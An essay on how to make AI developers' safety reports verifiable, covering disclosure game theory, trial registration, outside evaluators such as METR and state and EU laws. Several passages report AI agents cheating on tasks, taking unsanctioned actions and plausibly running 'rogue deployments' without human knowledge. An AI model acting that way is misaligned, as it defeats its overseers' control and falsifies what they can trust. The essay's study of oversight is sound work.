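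Bertomeu then combines the number with a label that the sender can choose freely. The label indicates a range of danger levels, and readers interpret the number within that range. In one numerical example, adapted here to AI, the developer wants lighter restrictions than its readers want, by half a standard deviation of the danger levels, which is a moderate conflict of interest. Two labels can then separate only the most dangerous tenth of models from the rest. Using the number and labels together leaves both sides better off than using either alone.

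Bertomeu proves that labels alone are better than labels with numbers when the conflict is small enough. The developer can then credibly use many narrow labels, so a number adds little. The number also changes how attractive neighbouring labels are to the developer, so the labels have to become wider to remain credible. The harm is slight, however, and in Bertomeu's illustration adding numbers increases readers' loss by only about 1%. When the conflict is large, the labels carry no information and only the numbers help.

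These results favour publishing both, since a number helps a good deal at moderate levels of conflict and does little harm when interests are close. But Bertomeu's assumption that the sender chooses the label before seeing its internal score fits AI developers badly, because they usually have their scores before they write the verdict.

### When the developer designs the test

A developer could follow all four rules and still choose a test that suits it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model of "Bayesian persuasion", the sender chooses any test and commits to publishing the result, whatever it is.

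Suppose 60 percent of AI models are safe, and a regulator approves a model for release only if it is at least 80 percent confident that the model is safe. Without a test, the regulator blocks every model, but a perfect test would let it approve the 60 percent that are safe.

The developer can do better with a less accurate test, one that passes every safe model and also a share *q* of the dangerous ones. When a model passes, the regulator's confidence that it is safe is

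0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q)

This stays at or above 80 percent if *q* is at most 0.375. The developer therefore prefers a test that passes 37.5 percent of dangerous models. The table shows what happens to 100 models, 60 of them safe.

| Test | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Total released | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No model passes |
| Perfect | 60 | 0 | 60 | 100% |
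| Developer's choice | 60 | 15 | 75 | 80% |
| Catches 90% of dangerous models | 60 | 4 | 64 | 94% |

The regulator knows that the test misses 15 of the 40 dangerous models, but a model that passes is still 80 percent likely to be safe, which just meets the regulator's standard. At that probability, the regulator is indifferent between releasing the model and blocking it, so on average it does no better than if it had blocked every model, and the developer gets all the benefit of the test.

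A developer could get a test like this by giving the model too little time, using weak elicitation or choosing a task that dangerous models sometimes fail for irrelevant reasons. Publishing the method wouldn't solve the problem. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) notes that in an extension of the original persuasion model, the sender does just as well without a promise to publish if its choice of test is public and its results are verifiable. Good reporting rules would create roughly those conditions. The paper also finds that a sender can sometimes get the same outcome even when it can choose which results to disclose, because readers take the selection into account.

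One remedy is for the regulator to demand more confidence that a model is safe before allowing its release. If it could credibly insist on 95 percent, the test that best serves the developer would pass only about 8 percent of dangerous models, and 63 percent of all models would be released. Another remedy is to let someone other than the developer choose the test, or to limit how many dangerous models it may miss.

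Such a limit requires measuring how often the test misses. A developer could try a new cybersecurity test on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has judged to meet its Critical threshold. If the test rated Astra as harmless, it would be too weak. This is harder for CB-2 because Anthropic has not yet judged any of its models to cross that threshold, so there is no known positive case to try.

Reports could at least disclose who chose the evaluators and under what conditions they worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a format for this information and scored 20 reports from developers and outside evaluators, which averaged 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2. The lowest average was 0.15, for integrity, which includes how the evaluators were selected and paid. The second lowest was 0.35, for access to the model and other resources. Readers of these reports would have had little chance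 of noticing a test designed to be easy to pass.

### Trial registration in medicine

Medicine has tried something close to the first two rules. Researchers register a clinical trial in a public database and name its main outcome, ideally before the trial begins. Others can then see whether the researchers changed the main outcome or never published the result.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. One would expect this drop if researchers had previously searched their data for a favourable outcome and registration made that harder.

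But patients were also getting better standard care around 2000, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. Comparing trials before and after a reform can't separate the reform's effect from these other causes.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids some of this problem. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* reports that 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89 percent) had favourable results, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64 percent). The unregistered group is small, and its researchers may have been less careful in other ways.

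Cancer research doesn't show the same pattern. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after accounting for size, blinding and industry sponsorship. One possible explanation is that companies registered their most promising trials first.

Registration also doesn't determine who designs the trial. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* examined 344 registered trials, of which 83 were randomised trials with disclosed results. Among those 83, 30 of the 55 industry-funded trials succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 28. Companies may have had better drugs to test, but they may also have chosen comparisons likely to favour their drugs. An AI developer that registers its tests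 would still be free to choose ones it was likely to pass.

These studies make it plausible that registration would reduce selective reporting by AI developers, but they are poor guides to how much. AI companies could also get round a register more easily than medical researchers can. A heart trial is hard to run in secret because it takes years and involves thousands of patients, whereas a developer can run a test privately in an afternoon and register it after seeing the result.

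### Filling in the form without informing anyone

Any detailed format encourages box-ticking. Dhar and colleagues call it "compliance washing" when developers satisfy a disclosure rule with information that is incomplete, flattering or based on weak methods. Ghosh and colleagues worry that readers will take a complete form as proof of a good test, so they decided not to give grades or set a pass mark.

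McCaslin and colleagues tried to write criteria that a developer couldn't satisfy with empty phrases. For example, they ask what experience the question writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed. They also had five people score two reports using a draft of the criteria, then clarified the wording. Specific questions are harder to dodge, but they make the form longer, and system cards are already very long.

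Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first reports under a voluntary framework backed by the G7 countries. The framework's looser format let a wide range of organisations take part, but made their reports harder to compare. There are only a few frontier developers, so for them comparability probably matters more than wide participation. They could put the full form in a machine-readable appendix and begin the card with one page listing each verdict, its threshold and the result that came closest to crossing it.

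A developer can also enter false figures in the form, but an investigator with access to its records could prove they are false.

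## Checks by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can see records that readers of a system card can't. If a developer reports a score of 62 percent on a private test, and an evaluator who has read the test logs publishes the same figure, the score becomes hard evidence that readers can rely on without trusting the developer.

Many developers should welcome outside checks. In the cheap-talk example with a bias of 0.05, the developer at 0.6 gets restrictions of 0.70 by saying "medium", so it would prefer to have an evaluator confirm the true figure and get 0.60. Others, such as the developer at 0.3, do slightly better with a coarse message. With these numbers, just over a quarter of developers would prefer to avoid a check, provided readers don't hold the refusal against them. Once readers can see who refused, they will suspect those developers are hiding something, which makes refusing much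 less attractive.

Evaluators are useful only if they have enough access to find problems, are free to publish them and don't fear losing the developer's goodwill. The table uses invented detection rates and assumes that 20 percent of models are dangerous and that evaluators never raise a false alarm.

| Evaluator | Dangerous models that get a clean report | Chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous |
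|---|---|---|
| None | No reports | 20% |
| Catches half of dangerous models and publishes everything | 50% | 11% |
| Catches 90% and publishes everything | 10% | 2% |
| Catches 90% but keeps quiet about a third of them | 40% | 9% |

An evaluator that has excellent access but withholds a third of its bad findings is hardly more useful than one that has poor access but publishes everything. Readers who see only reports without bad findings can't tell whether the evaluator withheld problems or lacked the access to find them.

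Outside evaluators' access to models varies a lot. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, and they learn little about how the developer built or tested it. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. At the highest, they can inspect everything and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Evaluators often have little time as well. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

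### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

The largest outside check so far covered four companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

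The companies had no right to approve that report, though earlier arrangements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. The new freedom seems to have been real, since METR published a conclusion unflattering to the companies, that AI agents inside them could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

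METR openly acknowledged the arrangement's weaknesses. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public that it had left. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR marked a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

#### Silent exit

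Readers know which four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. Dye's model describes this situation, in which a firm with bad news can pass for a firm with no news. The problem is worse because a company could read METR's private report before deciding whether to approve anything.

Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to have joined or not, and that a tenth of the companies that join later leave for innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff time. If safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Dye's formula implies that a company gains by leaving when its result is in the worst 43 percent. Companies that never joined also suffer, because outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that left to hide bad results.

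The temptation was probably weaker in METR's pilot. METR wrote about the industry as a whole and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a company with poor results had less to avoid. This also made the report less useful to anyone who wanted to know which company was most careful.

#### Unmarked redactions and unflattering claims

METR acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text does not mark these removals. The removals seem to have made METR's warnings look less well supported rather than hidden a separate problem. But when the evidence for a claim is thin, readers cannot tell whether METR had little evidence or a company removed it.

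METR also withheld some information itself, in some cases leaving out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to ...". Those are good reasons to cut a claim, but METR may not have applied them equally to flattering claims, since it says that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment calls. It still stands by its conclusions.

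These concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in something nobody had tried before. They are a poor model for a permanent system, and METR itself wants clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

### What changed by November

METR got better terms for its next large project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

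Marking the redactions showed how large they were. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside scientists who might interpret it differently cannot examine it.

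A House of Commons committee has run into the same problem. On 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that he saw a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

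Even with these redactions, the public learned things from METR that it would not have learned from Anthropic. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described a significant speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

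Anthropic's public phrase gave a clear upper limit and agreed with the company's central estimate. But it covered everything from a slight speedup to almost a doubling, and it left out the doubt about the limit. A reader as sceptical as the buyers in Grossman's example would have guessed a speedup of just under 2x. Most readers are less sceptical, and they needed to hear from someone who had seen the private version.

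METR also publicly disagreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessments, in which evaluators work in the developer's offices and have access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. METR's work at Anthropic is moving towards this model. Regulators already use it in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and federal bank examiners are permanently present at the largest American banks.

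The early trials in AI were small. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments instead, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The evaluator would have the final say over the text. The developer could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected any others.

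A developer that decides when to invite evaluators can invite them when it expects to do well. Keeping evaluators on site continuously prevents this, and a report every quarter makes a missing one obvious. But evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for a year may befriend them or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, requiring a waiting period before they can join a company they have assessed, and having their off-site colleagues review the findings.

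Anthropic has adopted part of this design. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised evaluators similar access.

### Labels for how much an audit proves

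Readers also need to know how much an evaluator had to rely on the company's own statements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

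Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the two highest levels are not yet feasible. For now, a developer determined to deceive its auditor about something important might succeed, so an audited disclosure could still be misleading.

The proposal would also limit a developer's ability to choose an easy test. Auditors could set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming results on tests the company had selected. They would state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed, such as when the company updated its model.

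### Retesting after release

Some outside checks don't need developers' agreement. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests of AI agents. In 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Developers can't quietly leave the tracker or redact their scores, and all the models are tested on the same scenarios, so readers get the direct comparison that METR avoided in its pilot.

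Retesting can't replace access, though. Gray Swan's results arrive when customers are already using the models. Testers with only the public version of a model can't see what it would do without its safeguards, and they learn nothing about models that a company keeps for its own use. A security startup also has a commercial interest in the results, since its services are easier to sell if AI agents look unsafe.

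| Design | What the evaluator sees | Who can keep findings from the public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's spring pilot | Internal models and companies' answers | Companies, by leaving silently or redacting | Readers can't tell who left, or what most redactions removed |
| METR's November assessment | Extensive internal data from Anthropic | Anthropic, by redacting | Readers know that evidence is missing but can't weigh it |
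| Embedded assessment, as proposed | What the company's own risk assessors see | The company, for sensitive details only | Evaluators may grow too close to staff |
| AAL-2 audit, as proposed | Non-public information about the whole company | The company and auditor, by publishing a redacted version | It can't rule out deception |
| Retesting after release | The released model | No developer | It comes late and misses internal models |

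The designs work best together. If a public retest contradicted an embedded evaluator's report, that would be a good reason to ask what the evaluator missed or left out.

### The White House deadline

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, several companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

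As of 5 December, the deadline has not passed. Anthropic already has three outside evaluators and should have little trouble meeting it. But a company could hire an auditor on time and give it only a week with an already released model and no right to publish its findings. Auditors will also start before they have standards to audit against.

### The evaluator's own interests

A certifier can profit from revealing very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a market in which sellers know the quality of their products, buyers don't, and a single certifier chooses its fee and how much to reveal.

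Suppose AI models' safety levels are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each developer values readers' estimate of its model's safety at that number. A certifier that reveals the level of every model it certifies can't charge much because, as with any fixed cost of publishing, developers with a safety level below twice the fee won't pay. The certifier earns the most by charging 0.25, which half the developers pay, for an average of 0.125 per developer.

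Now suppose the certifier reveals nothing and gives a certificate to anyone who pays 0.5. If every developer buys one, readers assume a certified model is average, at 0.5. If they also assume any model without a certificate is the worst possible, at 0, every developer is willing to pay 0.5 to avoid that. The certifier earns four times as much, and readers learn nothing. When some products are so bad that nobody should buy them, Lizzeri's certifier reveals only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

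The result depends on readers treating an uncertified model as terrible but ignoring what the certificate means. The White House deadline could encourage similar behaviour if the public asks only whether a company has an auditor. Publishing each audit's assurance level and terms would make an empty certificate easier to recognise.

#### Who pays

The certifier in Lizzeri's model cares only about fees. By contrast, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

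Access can create dependence too. METR's site lists 15 reports on particular models' capabilities, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). METR could buy access to a closed American model after release and test it, but it can't study the internal models that worry it most unless the developer gives it access. A company that dislikes a report can decline the next assessment, without needing to cut METR's funding.

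Commercial auditors also depend financially on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that would reduce this dependence. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the auditor and decide whether to keep it.

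#### A second evaluator

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because a rival can win customers by offering a more informative certificate at a lower price. But this works only if developers with good products can choose the more informative certifier and readers know which one it is.

A second evaluator can help or harm, depending on who decides what to publish. One evaluator in the earlier table gives a clean report to 40 percent of dangerous models, and a model it approves has a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. If two such evaluators must both publish, and their omissions are independent, a model with two clean reports has a 4 percent chance of being dangerous. If the developer can hire both and publish whichever report it likes better, a model with a clean published report has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous.

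Two evaluators' omissions may not be independent, because nonprofits that both fear losing access to the same company will tend to stay silent about the same things. A better second evaluator would depend on someone other than that company. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own account of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions before Anthropic published anything about those tests.

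### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on a developer's employees as well as on testing its systems, because employees know which tests failed, which results surprised people and which documents to ask for. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed that the rules for employees talking to evaluators can be uncertain.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules for handling sensitive information, in a "significant breach of trust" (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026). OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

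The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements what information the researchers shared or what their instructions were. But the dispute could affect future evaluations whoever is right. An employee who isn't sure what the company allows will probably tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator won't know what was left out. Charnock and colleagues mention the related risk that staff will censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would protect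 a company from real leaks and protect employees who follow them.

### Whether there is anything to verify

Cotra thinks it is premature to talk about verifying developers' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are so imprecise. She is right about the developers' conclusions, since no auditor can verify that a risk is "low" unless the developer has said what would make that statement false.

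An evaluator can still check the facts behind a verdict, as METR did when it found that one of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey had never directly answered the main question. It can also measure something the developer described loosely, as METR did with a figure of 1.97 that made Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" more precise, even though Anthropic had not set out to make a testable claim. Before an assessment starts, an evaluator can ask the developer to restate its claim with a threshold, and report whether the developer refuses.

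Publishing far more of the underlying evidence, as Cotra recommends, would also let outside scientists judge the evaluators. If METR published only a verdict on a company, readers could not tell a careful investigation from one that favored the company. Cotra concedes that METR's own disclosure has limits too, since its report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not include the prompts.

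The November assessment of Anthropic shows how hard this recommendation is to follow. METR had the evidence, but the public got little of the most informative part. When a company has a good reason to keep such evidence secret, the next best option is to let more people check it in confidence. A second evaluator or a parliamentary committee could read the unredacted report and publish whether it agrees with the conclusions, without revealing the evidence behind them.

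### Terms for a commitment

A company should agree to the terms before the evaluator starts work, and preferably before it has its own results, because after a bad result it has a strong incentive to ask for less access or more redactions. The agreement should set what the evaluator can see, what staff may discuss, which kinds of information the company may redact, and when the report will appear.

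The evaluator should announce when a company leaves an assessment. Charnock and colleagues discuss a clause that would let a developer block the findings but still require disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. In the earlier example, where a tenth of participants leave for innocent reasons, announcing exits means that companies benefit from hiding only the worst 24 percent of results, rather than the worst 43 percent. Some companies with bad results can still claim they left because they were too busy. The evaluator could make that excuse harder to use by stating whether the company had already seen the findings when it left.

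Each redaction needs a mark where the text is missing, a reason, and a statement of whether the conclusions depend on the missing text. Evaluators can already do some of this. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four stated criteria. It would also help readers to know whether the missing material was favourable to the company. A note such as "Two findings removed as trade secrets, both unfavourable, neither essential to our conclusion" would let them adjust their view in the right direction without giving competitors anything useful.

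## Legal duties and penalties for false statements

A developer can turn an evaluator away or leave an assessment early, but a law can require every developer to report and can penalize false reports. The basic cheap-talk model assumes there is no penalty for lying, so adding one changes what developers can credibly tell readers.

### What changes when lying has a cost

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a loss for false messages to Crawford and Sobel's game. Each message has a literal meaning, such as "the danger level is 0.6", and the sender loses more the further this meaning is from the truth. The loss could come from random audits, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying.

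Kartik's sender wants to look better than it is, which for an AI developer means understating the danger. A developer with danger level θ that reports a level of *m* now tries to minimise

(a − (θ − b))² + k(m − θ)²

The first part is the loss from restrictions the developer doesn't want. The second is the penalty for lying, weighted by *k*. If *k* is zero, the model is cheap talk again.

Suppose the bias is 0.25, at which cheap talk tells the reader nothing. With any positive *k*, developers with the most dangerous models now reveal their exact danger level. They still understate it, but a reader who sees a report of *m* can work out the truth from Kartik's solution:

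θ = m + (b/k)(1 − e^(−k(1 − m)/b))

In the basic game, readers could not correct for understatement because the developer could respond by understating the danger even more. When false statements are penalized, each further step from the truth adds a larger penalty than the last, so the developer stops at a point the reader can predict.

The correction works only down to a certain danger level. Developers with models safer than that also need to understate the danger to stand out, but they can't understate it enough because nobody can claim a danger below zero. They all report zero, so the reader can't tell them apart.

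| Weight on lying (k) | Report from a developer at 0.8 | Danger levels that all report zero | Reader's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uninformative | No report is informative | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0 to 0.72 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 to 0.34 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0 to 0.10 | Below 0.001 |

When the penalty has a weight of 1, a developer whose danger level is 0.80 reports 0.60, and the reader correctly infers 0.80. The developer is still penalized for the false report, even though it deceives nobody. If the developer honestly reported 0.80, the reader would expect the usual understatement and infer 0.94. A moderate penalty therefore makes reports much more informative without making honesty worthwhile. Only a heavy penalty brings most reports close to the truth.

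### How a penalty can encourage vagueness

So far the developer has had to name an exact level. In an extension, Kartik also lets the sender say nothing or give a range, with no penalty for any range that includes the truth. This option doesn't help a sender that always wants to look as good as possible, because sceptical readers treat "between 0.3 and 0.8" as 0.8.

Deversi and colleagues found that many readers are less sceptical than this. If a reader takes the middle of the range, a developer at 0.8 with a bias of 0.25 can write "between 0.3 and 0.8" and get the restrictions it wants, 0.55. The statement is true, so the developer pays no penalty.

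A word like "moderate" is even safer for the developer than a range, because an investigator can check whether the true score falls within a range. Suppose prosecutors would have a 50 percent chance of proving that a specific score was false, but only a 2 percent chance of proving that "moderate ability" was. If the fine is $1 million, the vague phrase saves the developer $480,000 in expected fines. If the fine is $10 million, it saves $4.8 million. Raising the fine therefore discourages specific lies but also makes vague wording more attractive.

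*Hiding an inconvenient truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011) tested what people do when they can be vague instead of lying. In each pair of subjects, a "leader" learned whether the value of a joint project was low, intermediate or high. The leader decided whether to contribute and sent a message about the value, and then a "follower" decided whether to contribute too. At the intermediate value, each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. But a follower who let the leader contribute alone earned 100, so leaders had a reason to hide that the value was only intermediate.

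In one version, the leader had to name a single value, which could be false. In another, the leader could also name several values or leave the message blank. Each version had 32 subjects, who played 21 rounds. The table, based on the 2010 working paper by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, shows what leaders wrote when the value was intermediate.

| Message | Only exact messages allowed | Vague messages also allowed |
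|---|---|---|
| Exact and true | 28% | 28% |
| Exact and false | 72% | 32% |
| Vague or blank | Not available | 40% |

Vague messages replaced more than half of the false exact statements and none of the true ones. Leaders who could be vague still gave the exact value 78 percent of the time when it was high, so a vague message usually meant disappointing news.

Followers mostly missed this. When the leader had contributed, followers contributed 87 percent of the time after "high", 71 percent after "intermediate or high" and 79 percent after a blank message, but these differences were not significant. When leaders had to be exact, followers contributed 84 percent of the time after "high" but only 33 percent after "intermediate".

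The experiment varied which messages were available but not the penalty for lying, and the subjects' own dislike of lying took the place of a fine. The lies also helped keep both players contributing, which may have made lying easier to justify. The results are good evidence that people use vagueness as a substitute for lying, but they don't show how strongly a company would react to a fine.

A penalty for false statements works much better when the law also requires developers to be specific. If they have to report a score, a threshold and details of the elicitation, as the STREAM checklist requires, they must either tell the truth or tell a lie that an investigator could prove. A regulator can spot a missing score just by reading the report, so even a modest fine for leaving it out might be effective. The penalty for false statements is still necessary, because without it a developer could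 invent the numbers.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million the previous year.

These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers certain ways a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can include these summaries in a system card.

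The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but SB 53 requires only summaries. It doesn't require confidence intervals, details of elicitation or a statement of what result would have changed the verdict, and it makes following industry best practice optional. A developer could probably comply by writing, "We assessed the model for biological risk and found that it remains below our threshold."

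SB 53 also prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and "misleading" could cover some vague wording. If a developer knew that its model had beaten every expert in its tests but described the model's ability as "moderate", the state's attorney general could argue that this was misleading. But the attorney general would have to show what readers understood by "moderate".

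Lawmakers added an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. This makes violations harder to prove, but it should also make developers less afraid of being specific. A developer that carefully estimates a risk at 5 percent and turns out to be wrong has some protection, so it has less reason to use vague phrases like "may" and "cannot rule out".

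The rule that developers must follow their own frameworks is more likely to encourage vagueness. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, so every precise commitment gives it another way to break the law. For example, "We will halt deployment if the model scores above 60 percent" is easier to violate than "We will take appropriate measures if capabilities increase significantly."

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But as Zhu points out, neither California nor the EU requires a list of the individual changes, so a general explanation can comply. Anthropic provides an itemised changelog for its compliance framework, covering four versions up to July 2026. However, the site hosting the framework no longer has the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

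Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

### The European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more detail than SB 53, but most of it is not made public. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

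A model report has to explain how testers scored the model and elicited its capabilities, and how the results compare with those of earlier versions and, where possible, of people. It also includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. None of the three companies that Reed and colleagues reviewed had published such conditions in 2025.

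The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

A report that gives only vague verdicts would therefore probably not comply. But under the code, developers still set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Charnock and colleagues note that model reports must describe how the developer uses a model internally, but that the code doesn't specify which details to give. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

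Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that answer a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Including incomplete answers is useful because a vague answer can be true and still leave out what the regulator asked for.

### New York and Illinois

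New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers then made the act more like California's law, so a vague summary would probably comply in New York too.

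New York may be able to require more precise disclosures without passing another law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could require particular test details if that authority extends far enough. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

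The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats much of the wording of California's law and adds an annual audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The maximum fines are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

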